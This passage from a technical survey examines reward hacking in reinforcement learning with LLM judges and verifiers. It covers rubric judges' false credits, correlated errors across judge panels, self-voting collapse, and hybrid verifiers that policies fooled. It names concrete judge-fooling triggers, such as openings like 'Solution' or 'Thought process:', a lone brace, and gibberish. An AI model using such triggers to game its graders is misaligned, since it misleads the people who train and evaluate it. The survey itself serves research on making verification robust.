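Either way, a high score from a stronger judge doesn't prove that the policy did the task. In this case, the training score, the reference score and a public benchmark score all rose while the policy was refusing to do it.

### Wrong verdicts and wrong criteria

In rubric training, the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as satisfied. This reward can be wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric omits one. Suppose a medical rubric requires advice to see a doctor if a fever lasts more than three days. The judge misapplies this criterion if it gives credit for only "see a doctor if you are worried." If the response gives the right advice but also recommends a dangerous dose, and no criterion mentions doses, the judge can apply the rubric perfectly and still reward a bad answer.

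Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. To find misapplied criteria, they gave the same responses and rubrics to three more capable models from different developers. Every 25 steps, they calculated

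exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| False credits before training, medical | 10.3% of verdicts | 4.8% of verdicts |
| False credits before training, science | 19.8% of verdicts | 5.5% of verdicts |
| Exploitation rate, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
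| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Best score on HealthBench | 0.293, at step 200 | 0.316, at the end |

The first two rows give shares of all verdicts, so the false-positive rates among unsatisfied criteria were higher.

The exploitation rate can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. If false credits stay at 40 per interval while genuine ones fall from 60 to 20, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. HealthBench scores are better evidence of harm. By step 450, the policy trained with the weak judge had lost a quarter of its earlier gain in these scores, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving.

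The false credits followed patterns that a policy can exploit on any question. In 36.0% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the response hadn't said, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or a response that only matched the general topic. The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. These errors are harder to notice than an empty response because the policy can keep writing plausible answers while becoming less precise.

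The strong judge was the same model that Liu and colleagues' policies learned to fool after 700 to 1,000 steps. The two experiments differ in their tasks and training settings, but the steady exploitation rate still does not show that this judge would resist exploitation in a longer run.

Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that does not require another judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those responses became when the rubric was removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without being shown it. In all four runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the three models' scores, while the training reward kept rising until the end or close to it. Moya and colleagues proved that training records alone cannot reveal hacks, but this measure is consistent with their proof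 because it also uses the policy's own understanding of the rubric.

None of this detects a criterion missing from the rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues had strong judges compare responses without a rubric, the judges preferred the original model to the one trained with the strong judge, on 78.4% of prompts according to Gupta and Joshi. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, whose responses had become more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant.

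This can happen because of how the rubrics are written. Every criterion in these datasets had a positive weight, and many required only that something be present. Suppose one response meets seven of ten equally weighted criteria and contains no false claims, while a longer one meets nine but contains two false claims that the rubric does not cover. A judge that applies the rubric without error scores them 0.7 and 0.9, so training favours the longer one. Arunkumar and colleagues deliberately created the same incentive with the verifier that ignored irrelevant reasons, and their policy also learned to pad.

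A better judge can strengthen this incentive by applying the incomplete rubric more consistently, so the remedy has to change the criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in the rubric before training. As evidence that such repairs could matter, Gupta and Joshi cite HealthBench scores of 35.9 for policies trained with rubrics written using reference answers and 32.0 for policies trained with rubrics written without them.

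*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the rubric varies during training. If the criteria have equal weights and the subsets have a fixed size, the average reward over all subsets equals the reward on the full rubric. A behavior that earns false credit on most criteria would therefore keep its advantage on average, and a false claim that no criterion covers would still not lower the reward.

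## Does combining verifiers remove exploitable errors?

Combining verifiers can lower the average error rate, but it removes an exploitable false positive only if at least one verifier rejects the trigger and can block the reward. Most studies of combined verifiers measure average error rates on a fixed set of responses, and few have trained a policy against the combination.

### What combining does to the error rates

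Suppose that two verifiers each accept 5% of wrong answers, and that a response earns a reward only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, a wrong answer passes both 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of φ, it passes both at the rate

p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

where p is the FPR of each verifier. With a correlation of 0.3, this is 0.25% + 0.3 × 4.75%, or about 1.7%, nearly seven times the independent rate.

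Designers often pair a rule-based checker, which errs mainly by rejecting correct answers, with a judge, which accepts more wrong answers. The table assumes their errors are independent.

| | FPR | FNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.5% | 10% | 0.895 |
| Judge alone | 5% | 5% | 0.900 |
| Either may accept | 5.5% | 0.5% | 0.940 |
| Both must accept | 0.025% | 14.5% | 0.855 |

Rewarding an answer when either verifier accepts it removes most false negatives, because a correct answer then goes unrewarded only if both reject it. Requiring both to accept removes most false positives instead. Rewarding when either accepts gives the highest J. For random errors, it also gives the highest J/σ of the four options once the policy solves more than about a third of its attempts.

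An exploitable error can reverse this ranking. If the judge accepts every response that begins with "Solution", a combination that needs only one verifier to accept will also accept all of those responses, however strict the rule is. If both must accept, the trigger alone is not enough, because the response must also pass the rule.

### One shared trigger is enough

The arithmetic for two verifiers that must both accept is too optimistic for training, because the policy moves towards whatever passes both. Suppose that each has an FPR of 5%, that both always accept a certain phrase, and that their other errors are independent. If the phrase appears in 0.1% of wrong answers, the correlation between the verifiers' errors is only 0.02, and their joint FPR is 0.34%. An audit of 1,000 wrong answers would contain the phrase about once, which is too few to distinguish this correlation from zero.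 But a response with the phrase always earns a reward, so the joint FPR can rise towards 100% if the policy learns to use the phrase.

A much higher correlation can be harmless. Two verifiers might both wrongly accept texts whose hash falls in the same range, as in the earlier thought experiment. With a correlation of 0.3, their joint FPR would be 1.7%, five times higher than in the example with the phrase, but the policy would have no pattern to learn from those errors. The policy's potential gain depends on the pattern that passes both verifiers most often, and that pattern barely affects the average correlation while it is rare.

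Requiring verifiers to agree helps when they have different triggers. Suppose one judge accepts any response that opens with "Certainly", another accepts any response that ends by praising itself, and each feature appears independently in 1% of responses. With 256 rollouts per step, each trigger appears about 2.6 times per step, but both appear in the same response only about once in 39 steps. A wrong answer with only one trigger gets almost no reward, so training doesn't teach the policy one trigger first and then the other.

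Averaging the two verdicts removes that obstacle. A wrong answer with one trigger then receives a reward of 0.5, while a real attempt averages 0.4 if the policy solves 40% of problems. Adding the other trigger raises the reward to 1. A larger panel lowers the reward for a trigger that works on only one judge, to 0.2 with five judges. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, policies did not exploit triggers that were rewarded half of the time. Averaging does not lower the reward for a trigger that works on every judge.

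Requiring both verifiers to accept an answer produces more false negatives, which lower the reward for real attempts and so increase the incentive to exploit a shared trigger, as with the strict verifier described earlier. With the rule and judge in the table, a policy that solves 60% of problems earns an average reward of 0.51 from real attempts if both must accept and 0.62 if acceptance by either is enough.

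### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced the same question before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from one specification, and a voter selects the majority output. The method assumes that failures in separately written programs are independent.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether independently written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions, and each ran on a million test cases, according to the engineer Ganssle's blog. The results rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) adds that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that several failed on the same input far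 more often than expected.

Some proponents of N-version programming criticized the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that the experiment examined one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. It therefore does not settle whether voting is still worthwhile when failures are correlated. It does undermine multiplying error rates, and unit tests can have the same problem. If two people write test suites from the same task description, both may forget the empty list, and a program that fails to handle it will pass both suites.

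Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail. Similarly, an audit of ordinary size would almost never encounter the phrase that appears in 0.1% of wrong answers. Shared failures have worse consequences for verifiers, because a policy that finds one produces more of the inputs that cause it.

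### Language models that make the same mistakes

Judge models share training data and methods, so their mistakes may overlap even more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

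Models from the same company agreed more often on both leaderboards. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed. Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy and uses the probabilities models give to each option. A stronger second judge may therefore make fewer errors than a weak one, but those errors may be more like the first judge's.

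Mistakes shared by a judge and the policy also produce false positives. Suppose a judge without an answer key solves each problem itself and accepts the policy's answer if it matches its own. If the judge fails on 30% of the problems the policy gets wrong, and their wrong answers match 60% of the time, it accepts 18% of the policy's wrong answers. If their wrong answers matched a third of the time, it would accept 10%.

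Kim and colleagues observed this effect when they graded models on HELM using another model's answers instead of the correct ones. The grading model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models. These results apply most directly to judges without an answer key, since a judge with a key doesn't need to solve the problem.

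Voting does little to fix mistakes that models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. If each model approved only answers that matched its own, requiring unanimous approval instead of a majority vote would therefore reject almost every wrong answer. But it would also reject a correct answer whenever a single model got the question wrong, so the protection from shared mistakes would come with more false negatives.

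### How many votes a panel contains

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted the correlation between judges into an equivalent number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the formula is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Kohli's panel had nine judges from seven developers. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority choice of 100 people counted as the correct label. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The formula that earlier reduced eight correlated rollouts to the equivalent of 1.7 independent ones therefore gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

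The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, and the best judge on 71.8%. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. The comparison slightly favours the single judge, because finding the best judge requires true labels. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating their error rates from their pattern of agreement, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

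All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and that label was wrong 9.1% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, it would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Choosing judges from different developers helped little. The average correlation was 0.389 between judges from different developers and about 0.44 between judges from the same one. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Having the judges reason before answering raised the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.456. Ambiguous items explain only part of the problem, since the panel still had 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

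The number of effective votes measures a panel's reliability on a fixed set of items, and it can be high even when the panel has an exploitable error. Nine judges with otherwise independent errors would count as almost nine votes even if they all accepted the same rare phrase. A pattern in Kohli's data comes closer to something a policy could learn. Of the mistakes on items that all nine judges got wrong, 51% were false reports of a contradiction, although only 16.5% of all items were contradictions.

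### Separating quality from shared bias

If judges share a bias, a statistical model might detect and subtract it. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models each judge's score as a mixture of the response's true quality and hidden factors, such as length or style, that sway several judges at once. The method estimates these factors from the correlations among the scores, without true labels. By default, it then treats the factor behind the strongest shared variation as quality.

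With 11 to 20 small judges, CARE beat the other ways of combining scores on 11 of 12 benchmarks and reduced error by up to 26.8%. Kohli's weighted voting did less well, but the judges, tasks and methods differ.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues also tested six contentless responses like those that fooled judges in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. A majority vote accepted them 44% to 67% of the time. CARE lowered the rate to zero for "Thought process:" and a punctuation mark, but still accepted the other four 37% to 50% of the time.

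If either method were used as the reward, such responses would still score higher than real attempts on hard problems. "Thought process:" would receive an average reward of 0.67 under the majority vote. Under CARE it would receive zero, but another of the six would still receive about 0.50.

Training could also undermine CARE's main assumption, that quality causes the strongest shared variation in the scores. If half of the policy's responses contained a trigger that sways every judge, the trigger might cause more variation than correctness does, and CARE could mistake it for quality. Once every response contained the trigger, the scores would no longer vary with it. Zhao, Shin and colleagues suggest adding a small set of human-rated examples where the assumption may fail. These examples would supply information about the truth that Moya and colleagues proved a record of verdicts cannot supply.

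Nobody has tested these predictions. Gupta and Joshi report that neither CARE nor the aggregation methods in Kohli's study have been tried in reinforcement learning. Their survey largely leaves out reward models trained on human preferences, so the gap they describe concerns panels of judges in RLVR.

### Votes among the policy's own answers

Some training methods take a vote among the policy's own rollouts. They treat the most common answer in a group as the answer key and reward every rollout that gives it. Gupta and Joshi report that in *TTRL* (Zuo and colleagues, 2025), 37% of these majority answers were correct at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct.

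The two figures are compatible because wrong answers initially differ from one another. Suppose that all 16 rollouts for a problem are wrong and the most common answer appears twice. The vote wrongly rewards those two rollouts but correctly rejects the other 14, so 14 of the 16 rewards are right. Training then makes the winning answer more common, and when all 16 rollouts give it, every reward is wrong.

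Gupta and Joshi report such a decline in a longer run from *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He and colleagues, 2026). The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the policy's reward kept rising. Measuring the correlation between voters once is therefore not enough, because it can change during training, which in this case rewards the voters for agreeing. Separate judges with frozen parameters would avoid this feedback, although the policy could still move towards responses that they all misjudge.

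### Letting a model overrule a rule

The combination with the most evidence from training uses a model to recheck answers that a rule rejects. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) developed such a hybrid in *From Accuracy to Robustness* after testing three rule-based checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on the hardest of four datasets they recognised as few as 78% of the correct answers. The checkers also missed more correct answers from stronger models, so a rule that works early in a project may limit training later.

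In the hybrid, the rule grades every response, and a small language model rechecks only those the rule rejects. This accepts the same responses as letting either verifier accept, with fewer calls to the model. On a fixed set of responses, the hybrid accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than the rule alone did, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were still correct.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepscaleR, a set of mathematics problems. Its average score on six benchmarks peaked at 57.3 with the hybrid and 55.0 with the rule alone. The hybrid added 25.7% to the training time. On a general science dataset, where the rule accepted only 47% of correct answers, the hybrid led by 3.6 points.

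TinyV, the small appeals judge described earlier, follows the same design. Gupta and Joshi report that its developers audited 226,000 responses rejected by a rule and found that 38.5% were correct. TinyV improved training scores, as noted earlier, but made each step take 6% longer. Gupta and Joshi also note that its false-positive rate is unreported, although that rate determines how much a policy could exploit it.

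The benefit of appeals depends on how many rejections are mistaken. If 38.5% of 1,000 rejected answers are correct, a judge with an FPR and an FNR of 5% restores about 366 correct answers and lets through about 31 wrong ones, so 92% of its reversals are right. If only 5% of the rejected answers are correct, the same judge restores about 48 correct answers and lets through as many wrong ones. This may help explain why appeals to TinyV did worse than the plain checker for three of four models in the experiments of Cai and colleagues.

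A model that rechecks answers rejected by a rule-based verifier can improve training even if it is inaccurate, as long as its errors aren't systematic. In Huang and colleagues' hybrid verifier, the model had a precision of 0.70 on rejected DeepscaleR answers, so three in ten of the answers it accepted were wrong. The policy trained with the hybrid still scored 2.3 points higher than one trained with the rule alone.

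### A more accurate judge that the policy exploited

Huang and colleagues tried to improve the hybrid by fine-tuning its model to check answers. The table gives precision and recall on answers the rule had rejected, averaged over four datasets, and the best benchmark score during training on DeepscaleR.

| Model that reviews rejections | Precision | Recall | Best score | Exploited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
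| None (rule alone) | – | – | 55.0 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 | No |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 | Yes |

The fine-tuned model was more accurate on both measures. But after about 450 training steps, the hybrid's reward rose sharply while the oracle reward, estimated with GPT-4o, fell steeply, and training eventually collapsed. In most of the exploits, the policy wrote either a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish. A rule that compares answers would reject such a response, but the fine-tuned model could override that rejection.

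Huang and colleagues tested both models on 13 kinds of planted response to see how vulnerable they were. The original model accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time and gibberish 20.8%. After fine-tuning, the rates were 29.5% and 10.6%. From this static test alone, one would have judged both models vulnerable and concluded that fine-tuning had made gibberish less of a threat.

The researchers suggest that the policy was too weak to exploit the original model. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same starting policy exploited the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model may have accepted a particular string almost every time, which the average for each kind of response would not show, and a policy can exploit the model with just one such string.

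The comparison may reflect a change of prompt as well as the fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues added the original question to the prompt for the fine-tuned verifiers, to give them more context. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, removing the question sharply reduced one large judge's false positives in mathematics. Exploitation also occurred outside DeepscaleR, in training on another mathematics dataset and on general science questions.

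xVerify-3B-Ia, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, was more robust. It accepted at most 1.1% of planted responses in any of the six main categories. In training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward, and the policy's score on AIME 2024 rose to 21.7%, compared with 20.4% for the best hybrid run. Huang and colleagues argue that written reasoning gives a deceptive response more opportunity to influence the verdict.

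Using direct verdicts doesn't by itself prevent exploitation, since policies trained by Li and colleagues exploited a judge that answered only yes or no. xVerify-3B-Ia was also far more accurate than the two models in the table, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.78, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of accuracy from that of the output format.

Any hybrid that repairs false negatives is open to exploitation to some degree, because it must let a second verifier overrule the rule when the rule rejects a correct answer. A policy may learn to exploit that second verifier. A designer can reduce the risk by sending it only those rejected responses that contain a well-formed final answer. This would exclude a lone brace, but not a wrong answer written in a style that the second verifier tends to accept.

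### Requiring a second check

Designs that reduce false positives require a second check before they give a reward. The check that renamed the trains in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* works similarly, and it removed the known shortcut without having to be more accurate overall.

*JURY-RL* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a vote among the policy's answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the most common answer then has to pass a proof check in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. In one comparison, training with this reward gave an average of 35.40 over nine benchmarks, versus 35.56 for training with the true answers. The result suggests that voting is much safer when the winning answer must also pass a different kind of check.

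A poor second check can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi describe *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao and colleagues, 2026), in which the verifier's precision was only 25% to 39%. Giving some votes more weight based on its verdicts beat plain majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using the same verdicts to discard votes made results worse, perhaps because this also removed many correct answers. A verifier that is often wrong can still be useful for weighting votes, but it needs a low false-negative rate if it is used to discard them.

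A formal proof checker does not rule out exploitable errors either. It confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but that statement may not express the original problem. Gupta and Joshi report a precision of 84.5% for the pipeline in *JURY-RL* that translates answers into formal statements and then proves them, so about 15% of the answers it confirmed were wrong. If those mistakes came from a recurring fault in the translation, a policy could learn to give wrong answers that win the vote and pass the proof check.
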